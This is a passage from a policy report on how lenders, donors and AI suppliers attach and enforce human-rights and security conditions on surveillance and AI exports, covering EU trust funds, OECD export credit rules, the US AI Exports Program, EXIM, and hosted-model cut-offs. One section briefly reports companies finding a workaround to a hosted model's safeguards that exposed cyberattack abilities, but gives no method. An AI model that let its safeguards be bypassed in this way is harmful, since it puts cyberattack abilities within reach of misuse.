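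Niger received equipment that is easier to turn against critics. The Thomson Reuters Foundation (2020) reported that the EU had allocated €11.5 million for drones, cameras, software and an IMSI catcher, a device that secretly tracks nearby mobile phones. Campaigners said the project also included a wiretapping centre and that the transfer came during a crackdown on activists.

Six organisations, including Privacy International, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They argued that the European Commission should have assessed the risks to human rights before approving such projects. The Commission replied that no law required a separate assessment and that its approval process already took rights into account. It said that partner governments were mainly responsible for respecting rights and that it could suspend funding if they did not.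 It had also told one of the complainants that it could not require a country to adopt laws of EU standard before receiving software, and that the fund had no mandate to monitor how a country used its tools after a project ended.

These last two points matter most for the leverage argument, because a lender or donor that may neither insist on a law beforehand nor check afterwards has given up its influence at both moments when it could use it.

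The European Ombudsman's inquiry team examined 20 projects. The resulting *Decision on how the European Commission assessed the human rights impact*, issued in November 2022, reports that the planning documents for only three identified a specific risk to human rights and proposed measures against it. Most of the risks covered in the planning documents were logistical. The committee that approved projects might have had just five working days to study a proposal. The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, did not consider suspension a sufficient safeguard, because it comes after the harm and seemed impossible for transfers of technology or skills. She suggested that for future trust funds the Commission present an assessment of human rights risks, with measures to reduce them, in a separate document or section.

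### What the Commission did next

Two years later, the European Court of Auditors (2024) reported that the general terms of every financing agreement under the same fund provided for suspension if the EU formally identified a human rights violation. One contract also made the delivery of equipment conditional on respect for human rights. This is the closest European equivalent to Norway's decision to hold back Cellebrite's tool in Serbia, and it rightly applies the condition before delivery. But the Commission added the clause while the project was under way, so it did not cover equipment already handed over, and other security projects did not systematically include it.

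The auditors also tested enforcement. Their findings concern migration projects in general, many of which involved no surveillance, but the same officials handled the surveillance projects under the same procedures.

The chance of detecting misuse was low. Of 58 reports that EU staff wrote after visiting projects, only one indicated that they had checked whether the project was doing harm. Ten programme officers said in a confidential survey that they had passed on allegations of human rights violations, yet headquarters had a record of only one allegation. In Libya the Commission took the new and useful step of paying a contractor for monthly human rights reports, but it set up no process for following them up. Some staff also did not know where the EU's projects were, so they could not connect a reported abuse with the equipment that might have been involved. However, consultants who reviewed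 130 projects found no human rights problem in 121.

The Commission was even less likely to act. It told the auditors about some situations that would lead it to suspend activities in Libya. The auditors found clear indications that one of these had occurred, but the Commission had suspended nothing. It argued that support had to continue to save lives and relieve migrants' suffering. The argument is serious because cutting off boats and shelters can hurt the people the condition is meant to protect. The argument applies much less to a wiretapping centre, but a donor that combines both kinds of support in one programme will find it hard to withdraw either.

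Equipment can also be used for a purpose that nobody financed. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is linked to the German Greens, cites a February 2024 Al Jazeera report that Senegal had used a special security unit to suppress protests. A €74 million project under the trust fund had created, trained and equipped the unit to fight crime near the border with Mali. The auditors had judged what appears to be the Mauritanian part of the same programme a success at improving public security, so the same support can produce either result, depending on who gives the orders.

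The EU's 2023 agreement with Tunisia, which includes money for border control, shows how far practice had changed since the Ombudsman's first inquiry. The European Commission told her that the agreement did not need a human rights assessment because it was not legally binding. The Commission pointed to the human rights clauses in its project contracts and said it would introduce independent monitoring in Tunisia in 2024, based on the system in Libya.

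The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission intends to guarantee respect*, from October 2024, is somewhat less critical of the Commission than the 2022 decision. O'Reilly found that the Commission had assessed the risks in Tunisia before signing, using criteria similar to those of a proper human rights assessment, although it had not disclosed this to the public or in its first reply to her. She also considered the reporting on individual projects sound. But the Commission had still not published a separate assessment, and it could suspend contracts only in "exceptional" circumstances, which it had not defined. The auditors had asked it to adopt, by the end of 2025, clear procedures for handling allegations.

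The contract clauses are also weak because a coastguard or police force that uses the equipment is not a party to the contract. The Commission said that none of its migration money for Tunisia went directly to the authorities. It went to UN agencies, European bodies and non-governmental organisations, and the standard clause obliges "the Organisation" that receives the money to promote human rights. Separate financing agreements between the EU and a partner government do allow suspension, but if the police commit a breach, the implementing organisation loses its budget before the police lose anything.

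### Export credit agencies and the missing standard on privacy

Western export credit agencies already review the social effects of the deals they support. OECD countries have had an agreed approach to these reviews since the 1990s, now set out in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Common Approaches for Officially Supported Export Credits* (2024). The Recommendation is not legally binding, according to the OECD's *Environmental and social due diligence*. OECD members follow it, but China is not a member.

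If an agency considered lending a foreign interior ministry $40 million for a network of face-recognition cameras, the Common Approaches would apply as long as the repayment term was two years or more. They exempt credits for military equipment and agricultural commodities, but not for police systems.

The agency first screens the application. A new project needs classification if the agency's share is at least 10 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or roughly $14 million. This project qualifies. Smaller projects need a closer look if they are in an environmentally or culturally sensitive area, or if severe effects on human rights are highly likely.

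Next, the agency puts the project in a category. Projects with significant and possibly irreversible effects go in Category A, which requires a full impact assessment and public disclosure at least 30 days before a final commitment. The illustrative list of Category A projects includes oil refineries, large dams, motorways and farms with more than 85,000 broiler chickens, but not telecommunications, databases or policing. A general entry covers projects with significant adverse social effects on local communities, but an official would have to decide that surveillance is such an effect. Otherwise the cameras would probably go in Category B, which has lighter requirements, or Category C, which is for projects with minimal effects and requires no further review.

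The agency then compares Category A and B projects with the eight performance standards of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies. The standards cover the following subjects.

- assessing and managing environmental and social risks
- labour and working conditions
- efficient use of resources and prevention of pollution
- the health, safety and security of communities
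- land acquisition and resettlement
- biodiversity
- indigenous peoples
- cultural heritage

None of these standards is about privacy or police conduct. The security part of the fourth mainly deals with guards a company hires to protect its staff and property. For a loan to a government, the agency may instead use the World Bank's ten standards, which add rules on lending through intermediaries and on consulting the people affected. Consultation might give residents a chance to object to the cameras, but none of the ten standards is specifically about privacy.

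The Common Approaches define social effects to include harm to human rights, and they mention torture and threats to life as examples of severe harm. A determined official could therefore reasonably conclude that selling face recognition to a police force known for torturing detainees makes such harm likely. The agency could then require a separate human rights review, attach conditions and monitor compliance. But each agency decides how to respond to a breach, and the text gives no standard for judging whether a surveillance system has adequate safeguards. Projects must also comply with the host country's law, a rule with the same weakness as Cellebrite's "lawful use" condition.

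The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Review of the OECD Recommendation of the Council on Common Approaches* records a broader objection from Amnesty International, which argues that the IFC standards fall far short of the checks required by the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, and that the agencies should use the main human rights treaties as their benchmark. This would make a practical difference for surveillance, since the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects both privacy and peaceful assembly.

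Some countries already ask exporters for more than the common minimum. Norway and the Netherlands have linked public export support to companies' commitment to international standards of conduct, according to Global NAPs' *Export credit*. A company that makes this commitment may turn down a bad customer, but the commitment does not bind its customers.

### Which conditions lenders enforce

| Kind of condition | How common | What is known about enforcement |
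|---|---|---|
| Repayment | Nearly universal | Lenders can often collect from accounts they control |
| Procurement | Routine in tied finance | The lender can pay the supplier directly |
| Exclusion of rival suppliers | Rare; two US offers in 2020–21 | Ecuador joined the Clean Network before signing; no confirmed payment in either case |
| Use | General human rights clauses in EU grants; specific limits rare | No suspension in Libya; Norway delayed delivery over data security |

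Lenders are best at enforcing conditions that they can carry out themselves. A bank that pays Huawei directly does not have to check whether the ministry bought Chinese equipment, and a bank that holds the borrower's cash can collect repayment without going to court. A condition on how the technology is used needs somebody to detect a breach and accept the consequences of acting on it. The EU did neither reliably in Libya, even with monitors on the ground and a suspension clause in the contract.

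The leverage argument therefore fails at its second premise for most deals, because the lender does not ask for conditions on use. The fourth premise of the misuse argument, that no effective safeguard comes with the system, looks correct for most of the financing described here. A recipient such as Mauritius may still have courts and campaigners that restrain its police, but the lender did not provide them.

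The failure of general clauses is only weak evidence that precise ones, such as a ban on running face recognition at demonstrations, would also fail. No public lender is known to have attached such a ban to its financing for a camera network.

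## What the United States requires of financed AI exports

The programme that the US government began organising in 2025 to support AI exports excludes Chinese suppliers from the product itself by limiting which companies may take part. Earlier US offers to Ecuador and Ethiopia had relied on the buyer to keep those suppliers out. The new programme has no comparable rule on how the buyer uses the system.

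### From an executive order to 33 packages

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. Two of its aims are to ensure that American AI standards and "governance models are adopted worldwide" and to make other countries less dependent on AI from US adversaries. Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start a programme in which consortia of companies would propose full-stack packages. He also directed federal lenders to support the chosen packages with existing tools, such as loans, guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance.

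The Commerce Department called for proposals on 1 April 2026, more than five months late. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as "sometimes marred by confusion". Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) from the International Trade Administration, the Commerce agency that runs the programme.

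The department designated the first 33 packages on 16 November (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). By then it was calling the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because an executive order of 29 September had introduced "Super Intelligence" as the federal government's term for AI. Commerce lets unsuccessful applicants submit revised proposals, so the other 45 may still be designated.

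Salesforce, an American business software company, leads one of the 33. Its package runs AI agents on its own and other companies' models, in a cloud service on US infrastructure. American diplomats can now offer foreign governments and companies such packages from what Commerce calls a menu.

These 33 are "pre-set" packages, which a consortium can propose without having a buyer. A second route opened on 30 November for companies that have found a particular export opportunity, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). A consortium on this "on-demand" route has to supply only the layers its deal needs, according to the Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page.

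### What the exporters must show

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), a notice published on 10 April, sets the rules for pre-set packages. The secretary of commerce decides whether a package is in the national interest after consulting the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. The notice lists four criteria.

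1. Compliance with the programme's requirements.
2. Potential to advance the goals of the executive order.
3. National security, including export controls, end uses, end users, cybersecurity and other ways of reducing risk.
4. The design of the cybersecurity layer and its alignment with American standards or comparable ones.

Officials give these criteria no fixed weights. They may designate any number of packages.

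The ownership rules are more exact. An American company with no foreign parent must lead each consortium. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from or be controlled by a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. American persons must own and control at least 51% of any company that owns the package's AI model. A package may use a foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, if an American-controlled company deploys and supports it and the model's developer is not in a country of concern. In exceptional cases, a foreign company may supply the models or most of the hardware for a package meant for its own country.

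Commerce also presumes that a package meets its test for US content if at least 51% of the hardware's value is American, but it can still pass a package below that share or fail one above it. The test is milder than the content rules that Chinese lenders use. Like those rules, it protects jobs and orders in the exporting country and does not regulate how a system works or what the buyer may do with it.

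Finally, the consortium must describe its privacy and security measures and the cybersecurity standards they meet. Under the notice, these measures are meant to secure the software and AI systems in the package. They would protect a police database against a foreign hacker, but a consortium can meet the requirement without addressing the case of a police officer who has a valid password and searches for a journalist.

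| Requirement in the notice | Norm it carries |
|---|---|
| No participants from countries of concern | Security |
| American-controlled models, and no Chinese open-weight models | Security; also keeps out most Chinese political censorship |
| Disclosure of hardware from countries of concern | Security |
| 51% American hardware, by value | None of the three |
| Description of privacy and security measures | Security, with some protection of personal data |
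| Description of end uses, end users and export-control issues | Mainly security |
| Staff training (optional) | Safety, if it covers reliable use |

The notice does not contain the phrase "human rights" or the word "surveillance". It also does little for safety, because it does not require consortia to test whether their models work reliably. Its requirements apply only to the exporters, not to the buyer.

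The third criterion covers end uses and end users, so an official could perhaps use it to consider human rights. But its heading is national security, and the Department of Commerce has explained its refusals in similar terms. Its *FAQs* attribute them to the four criteria and give the example of a consortium member whose staff are under criminal investigation over export controls. None of the reasons given concerns how a buyer might treat its own citizens.

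The ban on Chinese open-weight models has some effect on rights, because a ministry that builds a public information service on an American package will not inherit the restrictions on political answers that testers have found in Chinese models. The notice does not settle whether a Chinese model altered by an American company would count as Chinese.

### A package without a buyer

Carter and Carter's results on courts and the press suggest that the risk of misuse depends mostly on who receives a system. Commerce designates pre-set packages before anyone knows who will receive them. Consortia have to name a target country or region but not a buyer, and the notice accepts preliminary export-control information that does not identify the end user. Commerce can therefore decide on a package in November without assessing a police force that may order it two years later.

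Commerce offers to help arrange deals with "trusted foreign buyers", but neither the notice nor the programme's public pages define the term. Officials could check a buyer's record more easily under the on-demand route, because a company that applies for a single deal must have a customer or at least a specific opportunity in mind. But if a consortium using this route supplies only the layers a deal needs, it might leave out the separate security layer that every pre-set package must have, unless Commerce requires it.

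Under the notice, Commerce also generally sees a stronger case for a package when American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. Such a buyer has a rival offer, so the programme steers companies towards the markets where a lender has the least leverage to set conditions on use.

### What designation brings

A designated package may receive introductions to foreign officials, a place at government events, priority in the review of export licences, and priority referral to federal lenders. The Commerce Department promises at least one of these when officials judge it to be in the US interest. It does not guarantee a licence or a loan, and each lender applies its own rules. Any condition on use attached to public money would therefore have to come from the lender.

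Licensing could also be used to check exports against safety and rights norms, though its purpose is mainly to keep technology from adversaries. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia and three other countries because buyers might pass them on.

### When the Export-Import Bank may refuse a loan

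The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM), the country's export credit agency, launched an initiative called ExportAI on 21 May 2026. It uses Commerce's designations to decide which AI exports qualify for easier treatment. EXIM (2026) promised to replace administrative "bottlenecks" with "streamlined exporter statements". According to the initiative's current page, which now carries the name ExportSI, these statements replace detailed certification of where an export's content comes from. Those certificates never recorded how a buyer would use the goods, so the change removes no check on misuse.

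The initiative mainly increases how much EXIM can lend. The bank now counts some foreign content towards the amount it finances, which in its example adds more than $80 million in support, an increase of roughly a third. Every loan must still offer a reasonable assurance of repayment. The page contains no condition on use and no reference to human rights.

The Export-Import Bank (EXIM) has little freedom to add a safety or rights condition. EXIM's *The Charter of the Export-Import Bank of the United States* (2021) allows it to refuse credit for reasons that are neither financial nor commercial only if the president, after consulting two committees of Congress, determines that refusal is in the national interest. Refusal must also "clearly and importantly" advance US policy in areas such as terrorism, nuclear proliferation, environmental protection or human rights. This rule, known as the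 Chafee Amendment, dates from 1978. Presidents have delegated the decision to the secretary of state.

A loan officer who fears that a police force will use an American system against the opposition therefore cannot reject the application on that ground alone unless a senior official outside the bank formally objects. The charter restricts only the refusal of credit, so the bank might still ask a borrower to accept a clause limiting how the system is used. But if the borrower said no and the bank then withheld the loan, it would arguably be refusing credit for a non-commercial reason, and a borrower who knows this has little incentive to agree.

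The charter also directs the bank to offer terms that are "fully competitive" with those of other governments, including governments outside the OECD's Arrangement, such as China. A clause that no Chinese lender imposes makes an American loan less attractive, so the bank's main legal duty discourages it from imposing one. Congress reinforced this duty by having the bank reserve at least a fifth of its lending authority, or $27 billion, for a programme to compete with Chinese export finance. The bank must also consider a project's economic and environmental effects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank*, but neither duty covers how police use exported cameras.

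After Congress renewed EXIM's authority in 2019, the bank adopted procedures under which the State Department conducts a single national interest review of a transaction, covering human rights concerns and other risks. This is the most promising safeguard in the American system because the reviewers know who the buyer is and can act before the bank has paid anything. It is unclear how often they have objected or on what evidence. Neither the launch announcement for ExportAI nor the initiative's page mentions the review.

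Under the charter, the secretary of state can issue a formal determination that covers whole categories of applications as well as single ones, but no secretary has used this option for AI. The secretary could, for example, have the bank refuse credit for live face recognition unless the law in the buyer's country requires a judge's order to use it, or refuse credit for any police system in a list of countries. Every exporter would then face the same rule, and the bank would not have to assess each police force itself.

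### A police loan, step by step

Suppose a foreign interior ministry asks EXIM to finance the $40 million face-recognition network described earlier, which it is buying from American companies.

The companies could form an on-demand consortium. If Commerce applied its existing criteria, it would check who owns them, whether Chinese firms are involved and how well the system resists intruders. EXIM would then assess whether the ministry is likely to repay. The OECD's Common Approaches might well require little or no further review.

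The State Department would review the loan on human rights grounds. If its reviewers had read that the ministry's police seize journalists' phones, they could recommend a determination against the loan, and the secretary would decide. Without such a determination, the bank would pay the companies and the cameras would be installed. Nobody in Washington would then be routinely required to find out whom the police were searching for, because the bank monitors end use only for a narrow class of exports that does not include police cameras.

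### Development finance and its rights rules

DFC, which made the offers to Ecuador and Ethiopia, must follow stricter human rights rules. As enacted, the 2018 law that created the agency bars it from supporting a government, or a company that government owns or controls, if the secretary of state has determined that the government engages in a consistent pattern of gross human rights violations. The law also provides for an independent office that reviews whether projects meet human rights standards and hears complaints from people the projects affect.

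Both provisions leave gaps in protection against surveillance. Secretaries of state have seldom made formal determinations of this kind, even about governments that their own department's reports criticise severely. The bar also does not cover private companies in the same country, so DFC could in principle finance a privately owned data centre whose biggest customer is the interior ministry. The complaints office depends on victims knowing that an American loan was involved, and a protester whom the police identified from camera footage may never learn even that a camera was used.

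EXIM had less in place in 2015, when its inspector general found that the bank had no formal grievance mechanism for people who said its projects had harmed them. Accountability Counsel's *United States* summarises the inspector general's report, which concerned EXIM's $650 million commitment for mining equipment at a coal project in India.

### Monitoring that ended with the debt

American law requires EXIM to monitor end use in one case, when it finances "dual-use" exports, which in this law means defence goods that are nonlethal and mainly for civilian use. The bank may not normally finance defence goods, but it has been able to support these since 1994. In 2011, for example, it lent about $64 million to a French company for a satellite that mainly supplied television and broadband. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, must report on dual-use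 exports every year.

GAO's *Export-Import Bank* (2026) describes how the bank monitors buyers. An engineer at the bank reminds the buyer when a report is due and alerts the bank's lawyers within 30 days if it is late. Depending on the loan agreement, the buyer may have to certify each year that it uses the equipment mainly for civilian purposes. The engineer then has until about the end of April to decide whether the buyer complied in the previous year, and refers doubtful cases to senior managers. GAO did not verify what buyers told the bank or assess how well the bank's methods showed how the equipment was actually used.

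In August 2026 the US Export-Import Bank was not monitoring any dual-use exports. Buyers had repaid all the loans for them, and the bank had financed no new ones in fiscal year 2025. Its board last approved one in fiscal year 2012. The board had too few members to approve any from July 2015 to May 2019, but that accounts for less than four years of the gap. According to GovWhitePapers' *Export-Import Bank*, which summarises the 2025 audit, the last case was a pair of satellites financed for Mexico in 2012. Mexico finished repaying in January 2025.

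So the oversight lasted as long as the loan. That suits a lender whose interest is repayment, but the risk of misuse can last longer. Communications satellites commonly work for around fifteen years, and a police database can outlast several generations of cameras, so someone who wants to use either for another purpose can wait until the loan is repaid.

If an end-use clause expires with the debt, a borrower can escape it by repaying early. Suppose that the ministry borrows its $40 million over ten years at 4.5%, could otherwise borrow at 6%, and repays the principal in equal yearly instalments. After five years it owes $20 million. By the grant-element formula, the remaining interest savings are worth about 4% of that balance, so replacing the loan with one at 6% would cost the ministry roughly $0.8 million, plus any fee for early repayment. The clause can deter misuse only up to that amount,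 and in the earlier example misuse was worth $15 million to the government.

A contract could prevent this by keeping the end-use duties in force after the loan is repaid. The lender could no longer call in the loan, so it would need another way to enforce the duties, such as control of software updates.

The duty also covers less than its name suggests. The bank generally presumes that an export is a defence article if a military body buys it or if the manufacturer designed it mainly for military use. A camera network for a civilian police force would normally meet neither condition, so the ministry in the example would not have to file a report. Even if the rule did cover a police system, the system would probably pass, because the test separates civilian from military use and policing is civilian. A certificate that no soldier had used the software could be true even while police officers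 were using it to identify demonstrators.

AI packages could revive the rule where a defence ministry is the buyer, because the Commerce notice lists defence among the possible applications. An American package that handled both military logistics and civil emergencies might need annual reports. The bank's practice would then matter more, and its record is mixed. According to Defense Daily, GAO found in 2014 that bank officials often made no timely effort to get missing documents. The bank rewrote its guidance in 2015, but a 2017 audit found that staff had sometimes judged compliance before the end-use documents arrived or after the internal deadline.

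More encouragingly, an American lender has required foreign buyers to report regularly on end use, assigned named staff to judge the reports and let outside auditors check the process every year. Congress could extend these requirements to police and surveillance systems and change the test from civilian use to lawful and rights-respecting use. Buyers' reports about themselves would still be weak evidence, but the lender currently collects none about police cameras. Congress could make these changes when it considers renewing the lender's operating authority, which otherwise expires on 31 December 2026.

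### Would American systems displace worse ones?

Supporters of the programme mostly argue that foreign governments will buy AI from somebody, so they should buy it from the United States. When the call opened, William Kimmitt, the under secretary who signed the April notice, said the next generation of AI infrastructure should rest on "American technology, standards, and values", according to the Department of Commerce (2026). Other officials in the announcement described American systems as trusted and secure.

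This is a reasonable argument about security. A government that runs its hospitals on an American package is less exposed to Chinese intelligence but more exposed to American intelligence, which some governments mind just as much. The ownership rules support the claim better than a promise from the buyer would, because they keep Chinese suppliers out of the package whatever the buyer does later, though the buyer can still run Chinese cameras alongside it.

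The effect on rights depends on the product. Replacing a Chinese language model with an American one probably improves the political information that citizens get. Replacing Chinese face recognition with American face recognition may change little, since police can search for the same protester with either. Beraja and colleagues found that imports of surveillance AI from the United States in years of unrest were associated with about as large a fall in election quality as imports from China, though the US estimate was less certain. If the package does not limit searches, the "values" in Kimmitt's phrase would have to influence the police in some way that the notice does not describe.

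The strongest reason for leaving out a human rights condition is that it could lose the sale. A buyer with a Chinese offer can refuse the condition, and McLean's work on World Bank loans suggests that governments use such offers to avoid conditions that expose them to scrutiny. But Commerce has accepted the same risk elsewhere. It made a ban on Chinese participants a condition of entry, although the ban can make a package more expensive, so it evidently thinks some requirements are worth losing customers over.

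A modest condition would also be easier to impose through the pre-set route than through a bank acting alone. If Commerce required every policing package to include a search log that the operator cannot alter, no American consortium could win an order by leaving it out. Chinese suppliers still could, and someone independent would still need to read the log.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that supports the programme, proposed something similar for other norms when Commerce asked for comments. It recommended packaging exports with tools that let buyers test American models for reliability and for resistance to attempts to bypass their safeguards. These tools would have carried a safety norm and given the recipient its own testing capacity. The April notice does not require them.

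IFP also suggested extra measures for high-risk destinations, including countries that have used technology to support human rights abuses. These measures, verifying where chips are and tightening cybersecurity, would help stop a government from passing chips to China but not from using them on its own people. Egypt, one of the eleven countries in the Institute of Development Studies' report on surveillance in Africa, is among the contested markets that IFP would put first. IFP's criteria for choosing countries are economic weight, Chinese technological influence and a habit of balancing between Washington and Beijing.

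Critics doubt that the programme changes who buys what. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use it as economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The amounts involved support this doubt for data centres. IFP estimates that EXIM and DFC have about $305 billion to commit across all sectors over six years, while large American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026. Spread evenly, the public money would equal about 8% of that private investment each year. EXIM authorised only $8.7 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO (2026).

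IFP replies that small interventions can change the outcome in a contested market, for example when a loan guarantee lowers the buyer's borrowing costs or insurance covers the risk of war. That is plausible for smaller purchases. The median surveillance deal in Beraja and colleagues' data cost a little over $20 million, a trivial sum for EXIM, but financing on that scale may be decisive for a poor interior ministry. American public money is therefore most likely to decide the purchase for buyers and systems where misuse is a serious worry, and least likely to decide it for a large data centre that investors would finance anyway.

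The order's phrase about "governance models" also extends to the recipient's own rules. Trump made the secretary of state responsible for helping partner countries develop "pro-innovation" regulation and for analysing regulatory measures that may hold back American products. Some such measures are ordinary protectionism, but others protect people. Ecuador's 2026 regulation, which requires impact assessments and limits how long officials may keep data, makes an AI system slower and more expensive to deploy, and an exporter could easily report it as a barrier. The order does not direct American diplomats to press for the repeal of such rules, but it does not distinguish them from protectionism either. If diplomats did object to rules like Ecuador's, American support for the export would weaken a safeguard that the recipient had adopted on its own.

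## Control that lasts after the sale

The US Export-Import Bank stopped checking how buyers used the dual-use exports it financed once they had repaid their loans. A company that provides AI as an online service deals with its customer for as long as the customer uses the service, so it might notice and respond to misuse years after a lender has lost the power to do so. Makers of telephone exchanges and camera networks had less control after the sale, because buyers owned the equipment and kept it in their own buildings. But governments also buy AI that they run themselves.

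### Three products, a year after delivery

Suppose an interior ministry uses one tied loan to buy three products. It installs face-recognition software on servers in its own command centre, downloads a language model to run on its own computers, and subscribes to a hosted language model that runs on the supplier's computers. The table shows what control remains a year later.

| | Face recognition on the ministry's servers | Downloaded model | Hosted model |
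|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier can see | Little, unless its staff maintain the system | Nothing | Requests and answers, if it keeps them |
| What the supplier can change | Only what the ministry lets it update | Nothing | The model and its safeguards, at any time |
| What the supplier can cut off | Licences, updates and repairs | Nothing | The whole service |
| What the supplier's government can do | Ban further supplies and support | Very little | Order the supplier to close accounts |

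Cutting off support for a locally run system tends to work slowly. Ecuador's camera network kept running, though many cameras were broken, after its Chinese supplier reduced support. If a ministry has bought a permanent licence, its facial recognition software will keep working without the manufacturer's help.

A downloaded model is a file of numbers, called weights, and the developer cannot recall a copy. The US government planned to restrict exports of the weights of certain advanced models under its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but it never enforced the plan. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the government removed that control category in November 2026. The ministry still needs chips to run the model, though, and if it rents them from a data centre, the data centre's owner can cut off its access to them.

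Every request to a hosted model passes through the supplier's computers. Anthropic, an American AI company, keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get around the safeguards.

The loan affects how much each side loses if the supplier cuts off the service, though it isn't the source of this control. If the bank paid for five years of the hosted service in advance, the supplier already has its money and loses less by closing the account. The ministry must keep repaying the bank for a service it can no longer use, as Nigeria must for its broken cameras. If the loan pays for the subscription one year at a time, the supplier has more to lose and the ministry less.

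### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

In 2025 Microsoft enforced a rights norm against a government customer. On 6 August the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report*, the unit stored millions of everyday calls in a closed-off part of Azure and analysed the audio with AI. On 15 August Microsoft opened a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and confirmed that its standard terms prohibit such use (Microsoft, 2025).

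On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the reviewers had never opened the customer's files. They had read Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements and staff messages, and found evidence that supported parts of the *Guardian*'s account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose outside sources had information that Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments.

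Microsoft, which hosted the data, learned about the breach from a newspaper and then took seven weeks to act. The unit apparently needed only days to move the recordings out of the Netherlands. Intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to the *Guardian* report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. The unit had intercepted the calls with its own resources, so Microsoft could withdraw storage and analysis but could not stop the interception. The unit may have lost some useful AI tools for a while because of the withdrawal.

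The company kept most of the relationship. Smith wrote that its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue, and Amnesty International noted that it still supplied the ministry with other products, some for security and military purposes. A narrow cut-off costs a supplier less than leaving and suits a hosted service, because the supplier can close one account and leave the others open.

Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* points out that nobody had examined what the military data contained. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* reports that the company promised a stronger review before it signs national security contracts and changed how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments.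 Both changes respond to the weakness that the case exposed. An employee whose clearance comes from the customer may not be free to tell Microsoft what the customer is doing, and Microsoft has promised not to look at the customer's data once it is on Azure.

### Two models withdrawn by order

The US government showed in June 2026 that a state can interrupt a hosted service for its own reasons. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate them from other users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

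The government feared that hackers could get past the models' safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyberattack abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen was narrow and had uncovered only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Outsiders could not easily judge the dispute because the government had not published the order.

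One of Commerce's legal grounds for the order was the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The regulation it used is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to every foreign person. The order also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

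On 26 June, Commerce let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to it. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

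This was a security measure throughout. A foreign health ministry that used Fable 5 to answer letters lost access for more than two weeks though it had done nothing wrong, and no ministry lost access for mistreating its citizens. Even so, no lender described so far has enforced a condition on use nearly as fast or as completely. Anthropic obeyed even though it disagreed and, by its own account, had hundreds of millions of users.

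### A duty that follows the chip

Until November 2026, US export rules mostly did not cover companies that rented computing power from data centres, so a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could rent them in another country. On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

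The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips, which score about 15,800 each. Data centres that work as one unit must add their totals together.

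Unlike a loan condition, the rule applies to later changes of use. If a data centre in Kenya buys 5,000 H100s for African customers and two years later wants to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence. So would a new owner who had no part in the original purchase. Data centres that already had such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

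Exporters, data centres and chip foundries must also investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them indirectly. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) had already advised exporters in June to trace a buyer's ultimate owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will consider import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, which gives governments a reason to police their own data centres.

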